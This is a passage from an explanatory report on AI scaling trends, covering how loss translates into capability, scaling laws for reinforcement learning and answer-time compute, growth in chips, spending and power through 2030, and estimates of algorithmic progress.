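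The last calculation assumes that software progress would continue regardless. It might not, since researchers need compute for their experiments. Some innovations are also scale-dependent, meaning their efficiency gains grow with training compute, so S partly depends on C.

### From loss to capability

Users care about what a model can do, and its loss is a poor guide to that. The corrected formula gives Chinchilla a loss of about 1.97, of which only 0.16 is reducible. Ten times the compute would lower the total by less than 3%, to 1.92, and raise the typical probability of the correct next token from 13.9% to 14.6%. We can't tell from these numbers whether the better model could debug a program that the other could not. Kaplan and colleagues warned in 2020 that smooth improvement in loss might hide what look like qualitative changes in ability.

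Fogelson and colleagues connect the two with a simplified model. Suppose an answer has T tokens and all of them must be right. If ℓ is the reducible loss, the model gets each token right with probability e^(−ℓ), so

accuracy = e^(−ℓT).

For an answer of 100 tokens, a reducible loss of 0.04 gives an accuracy of 2%. Repeatedly halving the loss raises accuracy to 14%, 37%, 61% and then 78%. Each halving requires multiplying compute by the same factor, but the first adds 12 percentage points, the next two add 23 and 24, and the fourth adds 17. A smooth law for loss produces an S-curve for accuracy, and a user may see a sudden gain in the middle. This calculation is crude because it treats tokens as independent and ignores that a system may correct its own mistakes.

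Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) report in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* that performance improves steadily with scale on some tasks but levels off or gets worse on others. They trained a neural network to predict a model's accuracy on 66 tasks from its earlier results and its losses on individual tokens. The network's average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for logistic scaling laws. Future scores were therefore fairly predictable, even though no single simple formula fit all the curves.

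Post-training further weakens the link between training compute and capability. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) reviews earlier work and reports that accuracy in controlled experiments often follows a simple power law in training compute. But after post-training, models trained with similar compute vary widely in performance.

Performance is somewhat more predictable when averaged over many tasks. Fogelson and colleagues point to a benchmark index, similar to the ECI, that correlates strongly with the logarithm of compute. This supports the earlier assumption that each tenfold increase in inputs adds a fixed number of points, but it doesn't help much in predicting when a model will be able to do a particular task.

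### Reinforcement learning

Developers now put much more compute into reinforcement learning, and its curves have a different form. Reinforcement learning usually aims at a pass rate, the share of attempts that succeed, which can't exceed 100%. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, found that an S-curve fitted it more reliably than a power law:

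P = P₀ + (P_max − P₀)/(1 + (C_mid/C)^k).

P₀ is the pass rate before this training and P_max is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute needed for half of the possible gain, and k sets how steeply the curve rises. The team used over 400,000 GPU-hours in total (a GPU-hour is one hour of work by one AI chip). The largest run trained a model with eight billion parameters on mathematics problems. The team fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of that run, and the model's pass rate then stayed close to the projected curve up to 100,000 GPU-hours.

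The ceiling depended on engineering choices. Using more precise arithmetic in the network's final layer raised the fitted ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61 in one comparison, while repeated runs of the same recipe differed by about 0.02. Allowing longer answers slowed early progress but raised the ceiling. Some methods that looked better at small scale fell behind at large scale. Only stable training recipes followed their projected curves.

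This is good evidence that a developer can forecast the rest of a training run from its first half. It is much weaker evidence for a general law, because the projection covered a doubling of compute and the test problems came from the same collection as the training problems.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, tried a harder test. They fitted two curves to the first 200 steps of training, then continued training to step 350, at nearly twice the compute. One was the S-curve above, and the other had no ceiling and rose by a fixed amount each time compute doubled. Both fitted the first 200 steps almost perfectly. After step 200, a model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the curve without a ceiling, while one trained on mathematics and code began to level off. Predictions were reliable for mathematics but much less so for coding and planning.

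They also derived both curves from a simplified theory in which reinforcement learning makes a model choose successful reasoning strategies more often. Within that theory, each curve is a good approximation over a limited range, which leaves the same ambiguity as in METR's chart. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) similarly concludes that researchers can't identify the ceiling without runs long enough to approach it. It also found that pre-training loss predicts performance after reinforcement learning fairly well, which links the newer curves to the older law.

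Longer-range predictions have worked in simpler settings. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) trained agents in two game-like environments, Starpilot and Craftax, and predicted the results of runs with up to 100 times the compute. The predictions worked much better for Elo scores, a rating scale from chess, than for average reward per game. In Craftax, the best model size didn't rise steadily with compute.

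Reinforcement learning can speed up progress for a while because it started with little compute. Khatri and colleagues note that the Chinese developer DeepSeek used only 3.75% as much compute for reinforcement learning on its R1-Zero model as for pre-training. They also cite a more than tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute from OpenAI's o1 to o3. Starting from 3.75%, one tenfold increase adds compute equal to about a third of pre-training. A second would bring reinforcement learning to nearly four times the compute of pre-training, so increases of this size can't continue for long unless total budgets grow as well.

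### Computation at answer time

A developer can also improve results by spending more compute when a model answers, without training it again. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) distinguishes between sampling many answers in parallel, refining one answer step by step, and letting the model decide how long to reason. The mathematics of parallel sampling is simple. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

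1 − (1 − p)^k.

If a model has a 2% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, ten attempts give an 18% chance of at least one correct answer, and 100 attempts give 87%. The user still has to recognise the correct answer, which is easy for a program with tests and hard for a legal opinion.

Whether training improves a model can depend on how many attempts the model gets at each problem. Cheng and colleagues found that reinforcement learning usually raised accuracy on a single attempt at mathematics problems but lowered the share of problems solved within 1,024 attempts. On BoxNet, a task the original model rarely solved, training raised one of their models' single-attempt accuracy from 3.8% to 9.9% and the share of problems it solved within 1,024 attempts from 34% to 51%.

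In a rule of thumb from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), accuracy depends on a weighted sum of the logarithms of training compute and answer-time compute. Each further doubling then improves accuracy less, though the two kinds of compute can partly replace each other. The guide also warns that very long reasoning can lower accuracy as errors build up, a reversal that a power law cannot describe. *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that researchers now use "scaling law" for any relation between resources and performance, whatever its mathematical form.

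The costs also differ, because developers pay for training once, while answer-time compute adds to the cost of every question. In the same study, the length of correct answers grew roughly as a power law with the size of the problem. A developer can therefore raise benchmark scores immediately by allowing more compute per answer, but repeating the gain means multiplying the cost of every answer again.

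### Whether the regularity points to something deeper

A pattern that holds over eight orders of magnitude is unlikely to be an accident. Kaplan and colleagues compared their formulas to the ideal gas law, which relates a gas's pressure, volume and temperature without tracking its molecules. They hoped for a theory that would explain scaling as statistical mechanics explains the behaviour of gases. The weak effect of network shape fits this comparison, as does Hoffmann and colleagues' finding that the split between size and data was similar for web text and computer code.

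The rule of 20 tokens per parameter has also proved robust. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) found that the parameter counts in the 2022 paper were ambiguous by up to 15.2%. Repeating the analysis with three versions of the counts hardly changed the rule.

The constants are much less universal. The gas constant is the same for every ideal gas, whereas Kaplan and colleagues write that the scale constants in their power laws depend on how the text is divided into tokens and have no fundamental meaning. The exponents can change too. When Schaeffer and colleagues deliberately shifted every model's parameter count up or down by as much as 40 million, the fitted exponent α ranged from 0.20 to 0.48. Researchers face a choice of this kind when they decide whether to count the parameters that represent the vocabulary. Besiroglu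 and colleagues also cite work in which better data lowered the optimal number of tokens per parameter.

Even the form of the equation is unsettled. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a formula that combines features of the 2020 and 2022 versions. In one test that extrapolated far from a limited selection of training runs, the Chinchilla formula's error was about six times the new formula's. With the full set of runs, the two did about equally well. Genewein and colleagues describe scaling laws as highly predictive over a limited range and cite cases where simple ones break down.

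The 2020 formulas implied that they would eventually fail, because the law for compute, extended far enough, predicted a lower loss than the law for data allowed. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that the two laws would cross at about 9 × 10^23 FLOP, give or take a factor of ten, and suggested that language models might reach their best possible performance there. Within two years, Gopher's training used about two-thirds of that compute. Progress continued, and the contradiction turned out to come largely from assuming that training data should grow slowly.

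The evidence fits a real mechanism whose strength depends on methods and data. Hoffmann and colleagues treated their exponents as changeable when they urged developers of future models to raise them. A deeper theory might explain why the curves are power laws and predict their exponents, but it still wouldn't set the pace of progress. Similarly, the gas law relates pressure to temperature in a sealed tank, but how quickly the pressure rises depends on how fast someone heats the tank.

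## Compute: how money, chips and power set its growth

Developers have increased the training compute of frontier language models about fivefold a year since 2020, by the estimate of Epoch AI, whose 90% interval runs from four to six. The compute of a single training run is a product of four factors:

C = n × s × u × t.

Here n is the number of chips, s is the peak speed of each chip in operations per second, u is the fraction of that speed the run achieves, and t is the run's length in seconds. Nvidia's H100 chip, launched in late 2022, performs roughly 10^15 operations per second. A cluster of 100,000 H100s running at 40% of peak speed would do about 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP in 100 days. The largest run that Epoch AI had identified, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

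### What the growth consists of

The performance of leading AI clusters has doubled every nine months, or grown about 2.5-fold a year, according to data from Epoch AI. The number of chips in them rose 1.6-fold a year, according to the newsletter Superintelligence's account of the same research, *AI supercomputers double their performance every 9 months*, so faster chips must account for the remaining factor of 1.6. Epoch AI also found that training runs have lengthened about 1.4-fold a year since 2020.

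Multiplying the three trends gives about 3.6-fold growth a year, short of the fivefold estimate. Developers may have made up the difference by devoting larger parts of their clusters to single runs, or by using less precise arithmetic, which chips perform faster. The trends also come from different machines and years, so their product needn't match the estimate exactly.

The length of training runs will probably stop growing first. A year-long run ties its developer to old methods, and a rival who starts later with better chips can overtake it. For these reasons, Epoch AI thinks runs longer than about nine months aren't worthwhile, and it expects frontier developers to reach that length around 2027 (90% interval: 2025 to 2029). If the other factors kept growing as before, compute growth would then drop from fivefold to about 3.6-fold. Developers could make up the difference by paying for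 more chips.

The same growth can also be split into cheaper computation and higher spending. Genewein and colleagues estimate annual growth of 1.5-fold in computation per dollar and 2.5-fold in spending. Multiplied together, these give roughly fourfold growth a year, which matches the largest runs of the past decade. Measured in doublings, cheaper computation contributed about 0.6 a year and larger budgets about 1.3, so over two-thirds of the growth came from decisions to spend more.

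Neither spending nor performance per dollar has grown steadily. Epoch AI estimates that performance per dollar of AI chips rose 49% a year from 2023 to 2025, with a 90% interval from 36% to 66%. It rose only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. The spending totals below are sums of Epoch's quarterly figures, and the last column is the change in spending multiplied by the change in performance per dollar.

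| Year | Spending on AI chips, in 2025 dollars | Performance per dollar, change from previous year | Computing performance sold, relative to previous year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $39 billion | | |
| 2024 | $120 billion | +23% | 3.8-fold |
| 2025 | $196 billion | +91% | 3.1-fold |

In 2024, spending tripled while chips improved slowly. In 2025, spending rose by 63% and chips improved a great deal. Total compute grew by fairly similar amounts in the two years, driven mostly by money in the first and by better chips in the second. Blackwell chips arrived when the growth in spending slowed, which was partly luck.

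Performance per dollar depends on pricing as well as engineering. Most of the money goes to Nvidia, which charges a high margin, and a price cut would raise performance per dollar without any advance in engineering. In late 2025, a dollar spent on Google's TPU v6e bought about 2.5 times the peak performance of a dollar spent on Nvidia's GB300. Part of that gap comes from Epoch's method, which values Google's chips at what Google pays its manufacturing partners and Nvidia's at what customers pay Nvidia. The figures also use the peak speeds on specification sheets, which real programs don't reach.

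### From revenue to electricity

OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. They rent most of it from cloud companies with money from customers and investors. In 2025 Anthropic had about $4.5 billion in revenue and $9.7 billion in expenses, including $4.1 billion for training models, according to press reports that Epoch AI compiled. Investors had to cover the difference.

Revenue has since risen very quickly. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and reportedly approached $45 billion by May. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times its 2025 figure.

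The cloud companies that buy the chips also increased their capital spending by about 70% in 2025 and planned similar growth for 2026. Epoch AI expected total capital spending on AI chips and data centres to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, almost 1% of world output. Nvidia receives part of this spending, and its data-centre revenue rose from $15 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2023 to $115 billion two years later, according to Epoch AI.

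These purchases now take up most of the cash that the buyers' businesses generate. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported in June 2026 that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. After that, the group as a whole would have to borrow, sell shares or draw on savings to increase its spending faster than its income.

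Analysts count the resulting capacity in H100 equivalents, the number of H100 chips with the same total speed. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the world total at 17.1 million, growing 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Epoch AI estimated that about 20 million had been sold by the end of 2025, of which perhaps 12 to 16 million were already running.

The computing power added each quarter has grown more slowly since 2023. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that it had grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with about sixfold in 2023, when ChatGPT's release set off a rush for Nvidia's H100 chips. Epoch's data show a possible further slowdown, but the change isn't statistically significant and could be a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin. If additions keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the total stock of computing power will eventually grow at about that rate too,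 because older chips will make up less and less of it.

The latest figures for one large supplier suggest the opposite. Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, according to a November entry in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Their combined computing power was 2 million H100 equivalents, double the previous quarter's total and more than OpenAI's entire capacity at the end of 2025. Unit shipments rose by about 65%, and more powerful chips provided the rest of the increase. One quarter from one supplier is weak evidence about the global trend, but it does suggest that Nvidia's schedule matters less than it did in 2023.

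All these chips need electricity. Stanford HAI puts the power capacity of AI data centres at 29.6 gigawatts, about as much as New York state uses at peak demand. OpenAI's capacity alone grew from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). The amount of computation it could run rose about 17-fold over those two years, because it had 9.5 times as much power and got 1.8 times as much computation from each watt. Epoch AI also found that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and large sites make larger training runs easier.

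### Training, experiments and answers

A company's total compute is a poor guide to how much goes into its next model. OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between R&D and inference (running finished models for users). Most of its research compute in 2024 went to experiments, and Epoch AI sees a similar pattern at other developers. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* describes the run that produces a named model as the last step in a long and expensive exploration that includes experiments at many scales.

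Epoch AI used disclosures from the Chinese developer MiniMax's public share offering to estimate how much of the company's research compute went to final training runs. Excluding its video models, the estimate was about 12%, with a 90% interval from 6% to 24%, which is close to Epoch's figure for OpenAI. If a company uses half of its compute for inference and the other half for research, 12% of research compute is about 6% of its total.

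A developer in that position could make its final training run eight times as large without buying more chips if it stopped all other research. It wouldn't want to, because it learns what to train from experiments, but it could double or triple the run by shifting some compute from research. Training compute can therefore grow faster than the supply of chips for a year or two, and it can also stall while supply keeps growing.

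Research and users compete for the same chips. In May 2026, Epoch AI noted that the hourly price of renting a chip had risen by about 30% since the start of the year, and *The Epoch Brief* (2026) concluded that demand for tokens was growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. Developers give up revenue when they keep chips for research, and they give up more during a shortage.

Newer hardware has eased the shortage more than its raw speed would suggest. Epoch AI's *AI chips* describes a new index of inference capacity that also counts memory and the links between chips, which often limit how fast a model can answer. By this index, the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while ordinary computing capacity, measured in operations per second, grew 2.6-fold.

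### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

OpenAI's GPT-5 may be an example of capability rising without more training compute. Each earlier main GPT model was about 100 times larger than the one before, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, and another such step would have required about 10^27 FLOP of pre-training. OpenAI hasn't published the training compute for GPT-5 or GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 used less than GPT-4.5, which was released earlier the same year. GPT-5 still scored 150 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a record at the time.

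OpenAI built GPT-4.5 the older way, with a very large pre-training run. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer he believes OpenAI considered it worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model, which the company would have seen as a disaster. For GPT-5, OpenAI concentrated on post-training, where it could multiply the small amount of compute used for reinforcement learning and still use less in total than it had for GPT-4.5.

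This is strong evidence against the idea that each better model needs a larger training run. Someone who looked only at the compute used to train OpenAI's flagship models would have expected the August 2025 model to be worse than the one before it.

OpenAI had found a better use for its compute budget, but that budget was also growing. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, and thinks GPT-5 probably took more compute than GPT-4.5 once experiments are included. Epoch also expected the next flagship model to use more training compute than GPT-4.5, once OpenAI had worked out how to scale post-training productively. A developer can skip an increase in training compute when a neglected method offers gains for little compute, but further gains take more compute as it scales the method up.

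### What could bend the curve

The firmest limit on compute growth is how fast spending can rise. For compute to grow fourfold a year while chips improve 1.5-fold, spending has to grow about 2.7-fold. Epoch AI suggests that AI capital spending could reach $1 trillion in 2027. At that growth rate, it would then reach $2.7 trillion in 2028, $7 trillion in 2029 and $19 trillion in 2030, which is almost a fifth of today's world output. Epoch considers such growth feasible only if AI begins to speed up economic growth dramatically.

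Leading developers can put off this limit by taking a larger share of the world's chips. By Epoch's median estimates, OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's AI laboratory 1.0 million and xAI 0.6 million. Together they probably used less than half of the world's AI compute. Recommendation systems, smaller developers and models for other fields used much of the rest.

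Epoch gives an example in which OpenAI and Anthropic start with a combined 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their compute each year while the world's total triples. Their share grows by a third each year, doubles in two and a half years and passes 80% within five. After that, they can't grow faster than the whole industry. Epoch calls the example naive because other developers would be trying to do the same. If four or five companies expanded together, they would reach that limit sooner.

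Revenue could become the limit earlier. Anthropic's $45 billion in annualised revenue was less than a twentieth of the trillion dollars a year the industry was about to spend on AI capital. The comparison overstates the gap, because the chips will last several years and also serve many other businesses. But investors still have to believe revenue will keep growing for a long time. Epoch AI calculates that Anthropic's revenue grew at an annualised rate of about 80-fold in early 2026, and says this pace is almost certainly impossible to sustain.

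Chip supply also limits how much compute developers can buy, however much money they have. According to a March 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the bottlenecks in 2025 were high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor, and advanced packaging, which joins the two, rather than the factories that etch processors. Memory has grown to nearly two-thirds of the cost of an AI chip's components, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Scarce memory raises the price of each chip, so a shortage can slow growth in both the number of chips and computation per dollar. And since the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip, a single disruption there could affect all the large developers at once.

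Power has kept up so far, but demand is growing quickly. OpenAI's capacity tripled in each of the last two years. Three more years of tripling would give it about 51 gigawatts at the end of 2028, far more than all the world's AI data centres have now. OpenAI forecasts a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027. Epoch AI uses 12 as an example, which would mean 2.5-fold growth a year. Chips that do more per watt would help, but power plants and grid connections take time to build.

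### Can the growth last until 2030?

The second International AI Safety Report, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), drew on advice from more than 100 experts, including nominees from over 30 countries. It describes the course of AI progress through 2030 as uncertain but finds current trends consistent with continued improvement. Developers have announced hundreds of billions of dollars in data-centre investments, which Bengio and colleagues treat as a bet that computing power will remain important. They think progress could plausibly slow or level off because of data or energy bottlenecks, continue at its present rate, or accelerate dramatically if AI begins to speed up AI research.

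Genewein and colleagues are more confident about the inputs. They think the recent pace might continue without major obstacles until at least the end of the decade, which would multiply effective compute by about 1,000. They cite investments in energy and gigawatt-scale data centres as support, but allow that the current approach could reach its natural limits by then.

This kind of extrapolation is harder to reconcile with Epoch AI's May 2026 analysis, which concludes that compute growth isn't sustainable "unless the world fundamentally changes soon." Epoch AI thinks frontier developers will slow their compute growth, come to dominate the industry, or both, but it doesn't expect growth to stop suddenly.

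The disagreement is about investment. At Genewein and colleagues' rate of growth, spending of $1 trillion in 2027 would rise to over $6 trillion in 2029 and almost $16 trillion in 2030. Faster algorithms could offset part of a shortfall in Genewein and colleagues' total, but not a shortfall in raw compute. The projects now under way make another year or two of growth quite likely, but growth at the past rate until 2030 needs an economic boom that hasn't happened yet.

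### If spending stopped rising

Suppose the world's AI compute tripled last year to 100 units, so that 67 of those units are new. Buyers keep spending the same amount each year, each dollar buys 1.5 times as much computation as the year before, and nobody retires old chips. Their purchases add 100 units next year, 150 the year after, and so on.

| Years after spending levels off | Compute added that year | Total compute | Growth over the year | Total if tripling had continued |
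|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67 | 100 | 3-fold | 100 |
| 1 | 100 | 200 | 2-fold | 300 |
| 2 | 150 | 350 | 1.75-fold | 900 |
| 3 | 225 | 575 | 1.64-fold | 2,700 |
| 4 | 338 | 913 | 1.59-fold | 8,100 |
| 5 | 506 | 1,419 | 1.55-fold | 24,300 |

If spending stays flat, compute still grows 14-fold in five years, compared with 243-fold if it had kept tripling every year. Growth slows gradually because the first years of flat spending still buy a lot of compute relative to everything bought before. In the long run, growth approaches 1.5-fold a year, and a tenfold increase takes 5.7 years. It takes 7.5 years with Epoch's lower estimate for chip improvement, 36% a year, and 4.5 years with the upper estimate of 66%.

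A developer that rents chips on a fixed budget would fall to the slower pace sooner, since it has no growing stock of its own. The example may also be too optimistic about chips. Chip makers pay for research out of their sales, and maintaining the pace of Moore's law required ever more research effort, so flat sales could eventually slow the improvement in chips. But weaker demand might force Nvidia to cut its margins, which would give buyers a one-time gain.

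Genewein and colleagues estimate that even if investment stalled, better chips and algorithms would keep cutting the computing cost of a given AI task at least fourfold a year. At a fourfold rate, a task that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years.

The effect on the best models depends on how one measures them. Fogelson and colleagues compare a developer with a constant budget to one whose budget keeps rising, with both benefiting from the same progress in chips and algorithms. For the reducible loss, the gap between them is

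ΔL = A[(g_a × g_h)^t × C₀]^(−α) − A[(g_i × g_a × g_h)^t × C₀]^(−α).

C₀ is the effective compute at the start, and A and α are constants of the scaling law. The yearly growth factors are g_a for algorithms, g_h for computation per dollar and g_i for investment. If g_a is 3, g_h is 1.5, g_i is 2.5 and α is 0.154, then after three years the constant budget leaves 50% of the original reducible loss and the rising budget leaves 33%. After ten years the figures are 10% and 2%, so the gap shrinks from 17 percentage points to 8. Fogelson and colleagues show that the gap eventually closes on any measure with a maximum, including ordinary benchmark scores, but they find that it doesn't close on METR's time horizon, which has no maximum.

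## Algorithms and data: how large the gains are and where they come from

If a developer's budget stops growing, much of the remaining progress has to come from better algorithms. The calculations so far have assumed that software progress continues at a steady rate of about threefold a year, whatever happens to compute. Software progress is the yearly fall in the training compute needed for a given capability, through better algorithms or better data. At threefold a year, a capability that takes 10^25 FLOP today would take about 3 × 10^24 FLOP next year. Published estimates range from threefold to twentyfold a year, and part of the measured gain may come from the growth of compute itself.

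### Two ways to estimate software progress

Researchers can choose a level of capability and measure how fast the compute needed to reach it falls. This fixed-capability method requires few assumptions, but the result depends heavily on the level they choose. In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022), Erdil and Besiroglu found that the compute needed for 60% accuracy in image recognition halved every 7.7 months, a reduction of about threefold per year. For 88% accuracy, it halved every 0.67 months, or about 250,000-fold per year.

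Comparing individual language models can give similarly odd results. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. If that rate continued for a year, the compute needed for the same performance would fall by a factor of 5^12, or about 244 million. Anson Ho, who reviewed the estimates for Epoch AI in February 2026, treats such cases as outliers and looks at the median.

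The alternative is to fit a statistical model to many AI models at once. In its simplest form,

S = a + b·ln(C) + d·t.

A model's capability S depends on its training compute C and its release date t, measured in years. S rises by b for each unit increase in ln C and by d for each year later the model is released. Waiting a year therefore has the same effect on capability as multiplying compute by e^(d/b). If b is 1 and d is 1.1, for example, a year of software progress has the same effect as about three times as much compute.

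In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues fitted a more elaborate version to 230 language models, using model size and training data in place of C. The widely used threefold figure comes from this paper. Ho and others later applied both methods to benchmark results in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). Scher's 2025 estimate relies on fixed capability levels. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), Whitfill, Snodin and Becker measured capability by METR's time horizon. The figures below come from Epoch AI's review.

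| Estimate | Method | Software progress per year | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Mainly statistical model | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 (95%) |
| Scher | Fixed capability | 16-fold median, 20-fold best guess | 2 to 200 (80%) |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, main result | Statistical model | 6-fold | 2 to 50 (95%, across model families) |
| Same study, simpler regression | Statistical model | 20-fold | 7 to 40 (95%) |
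| Same study, direct comparison | Fixed capability | 10-fold | 2 to 400 (range) |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Statistical model | 3-fold | 2 to 40 (95%) |

Over five years, efficiency would increase 243-fold if it grew threefold a year and 3.2 million-fold if it grew twentyfold a year. Ho's best guess, including post-training, is about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50, though he says this guess might change from one day to the next.

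### Why the estimates disagree

Developers often keep their training compute secret, and benchmarks saturate quickly, so every estimate rests on few good data points. The studies also measure different things. The 2024 study covered only pre-training and measured how well models predicted text. The later ones used benchmarks or task lengths, which also reflect post-training and data that developers chose to suit the tests. If a developer trains specifically for benchmarks, its software progress will appear faster on them than it does to its customers.

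Parker Whitfill raised a more damaging objection in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (2025). The statistical models treat software quality as a function of the date, as if all laboratories had equally good methods at any one time. If the laboratories with better methods get good results from relatively little data, the regression will underestimate how much additional data helps. The estimate of b will then be too small, and because b is in the denominator of d/b, the estimated rate of software progress will be too high. The error would go the other way if the laboratories with the best methods also trained on the most data.

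Experiments that hold the algorithm fixed, such as those behind the Chinchilla formula, avoid this problem. The corrected formula's exponent for training data is 0.366, about nine times the regression's exponent of around 0.04. Whitfill estimates, as a first pass, that the regression overstated algorithmic progress about ninefold. If this applied to the whole threefold estimate, efficiency would triple every nine years instead of every year. Ho calls the objection "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" of his own paper.

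He still thinks a rate of several times a year is likely, because quite different methods give similar estimates. For example, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but did much better on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and the improvement corresponds to a gain of two- to fivefold a year. But he also wonders how the changes he can list could add up to so much. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so tenfold yearly progress would make the later model a million times more efficient, yet their designs don't look that different.

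### Gains that grow with compute

Most estimates assume that an innovation saves the same share of compute at every scale. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by training old and new designs. They started with a 3.6-million-parameter Transformer, changed one component at a time, and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same loss.

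The largest efficiency gain from any single component tested was 1.87-fold. It came from moving normalisation, a step that keeps the network's internal signals at a stable size, to before each layer's main calculation. A better way of encoding word positions gave 1.44-fold, a newer activation function gave 1.17-fold, and different learning-rate schedules gave almost nothing. The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains from four improvements made since 2017 predicts a 3.55-fold gain, but reverting all four at once showed a combined gain of only 1.33-fold.

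The team then compared the Transformer with the LSTM (long short-term memory), the design it replaced. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and carries a running summary forward, while a Transformer can relate each token directly to the tokens before it. The team trained LSTMs of up to 20.5 million parameters and Transformers of up to 29 million, tuned the learning rate for each design, and fitted this formula to the best results at each level of compute:

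L − 1.9 = A·C^(−α).

The exponent α was 0.067 for the LSTM, 0.089 for a Transformer with early components and 0.093 for a modern one. A higher exponent means that extra compute lowers the loss faster. To bring the reducible loss down to 3.4, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern Transformer. To reach 2.5, it needed 29 times as much. The Transformer reached these levels with about 10^15 and 3 × 10^16 FLOP. (The paper's first version gave 6.3 and 26 at about the same points, and many discussions still quote those figures.)

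Setting the two designs' losses equal shows how the advantage grows. If an early Transformer uses compute C and the LSTM needs G times as much to match it, then

G ∝ C^(α_T/α_L − 1).

With exponents of 0.089 and 0.067, the Transformer's advantage, G, grows roughly as C^0.33, so it slightly more than doubles with each tenfold increase in compute. Gundlach and colleagues estimate it was 77-fold at 2017 compute levels. The compute used for notable models then grew 4.1-fold a year, or about 4,750-fold by 2023. On these curves, that growth multiplies the advantage by 16, to more than 1,200-fold, without any new invention after 2017.

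Gundlach and colleagues identify one other scale-dependent innovation, the switch to the Chinchilla rule for dividing compute between model size and data, which replaced advice from 2020. At large scale, the share of compute wasted by following the old advice grew with the budget. They calculate that the switch gives a 3.7-fold gain at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for 2023.

Together, the changes account for a 3,360-fold gain over the LSTM at 2023's level of compute. Moving to a Transformer with the old size-to-data split contributes 352-fold, the Chinchilla rule 3.7-fold and everything else 2.6-fold. The first two changes, whose gains depend on scale, make up 88% of the total in logarithms. Most of the rest is a twofold gain from mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network for each token. The twofold figure comes from other studies. By contrast, *Algorithmic progress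 in language models* credited the Transformer with about a fifth of all gains, equivalent to nearly two years of progress.

These results mean that the rate of software progress depends on the choice of baseline. If developers kept training the same mixture-of-experts Transformer with ever more compute, its efficiency relative to an LSTM would rise by about 63% a year without any new ideas. It would stay twice as efficient as an ordinary Transformer, so measured against that baseline there would be no progress.

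### How far the extrapolation holds

The LSTM runs used less than 10^17 FLOP. On the fitted curves, an LSTM would need more than 10^25 FLOP, about eight orders of magnitude beyond the data, to match a Transformer trained with 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP. The power laws fit the experimental range very closely, but that is weak evidence that they hold so far outside it.

Gundlach and colleagues tested how the total gain changes if the gap between the two exponents is 25% larger or smaller. When they kept the loss measured at 10^16 FLOP fixed, the gain ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. Without that constraint, it ranged from 17-fold to 2.16 million-fold. The narrower range is more informative because the wider one includes curves that contradict the experiments, but even the narrower range spans a factor of 74. In all cases, the two scale-dependent changes accounted for most of the gain.

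An independent estimate suggests that the curve may be too steep. Gundlach and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Sanderson and others that put the Transformer's advantage at 20- to 50-fold at around 10^19 FLOP. Their curve gives a 77-fold advantage over LSTMs at 2017's compute (about 3 × 10^18 FLOP), and more at 10^19. The comparison may also disadvantage LSTMs, because researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers and very little time learning how to scale LSTMs. Better settings for large LSTMs could shrink the gap.

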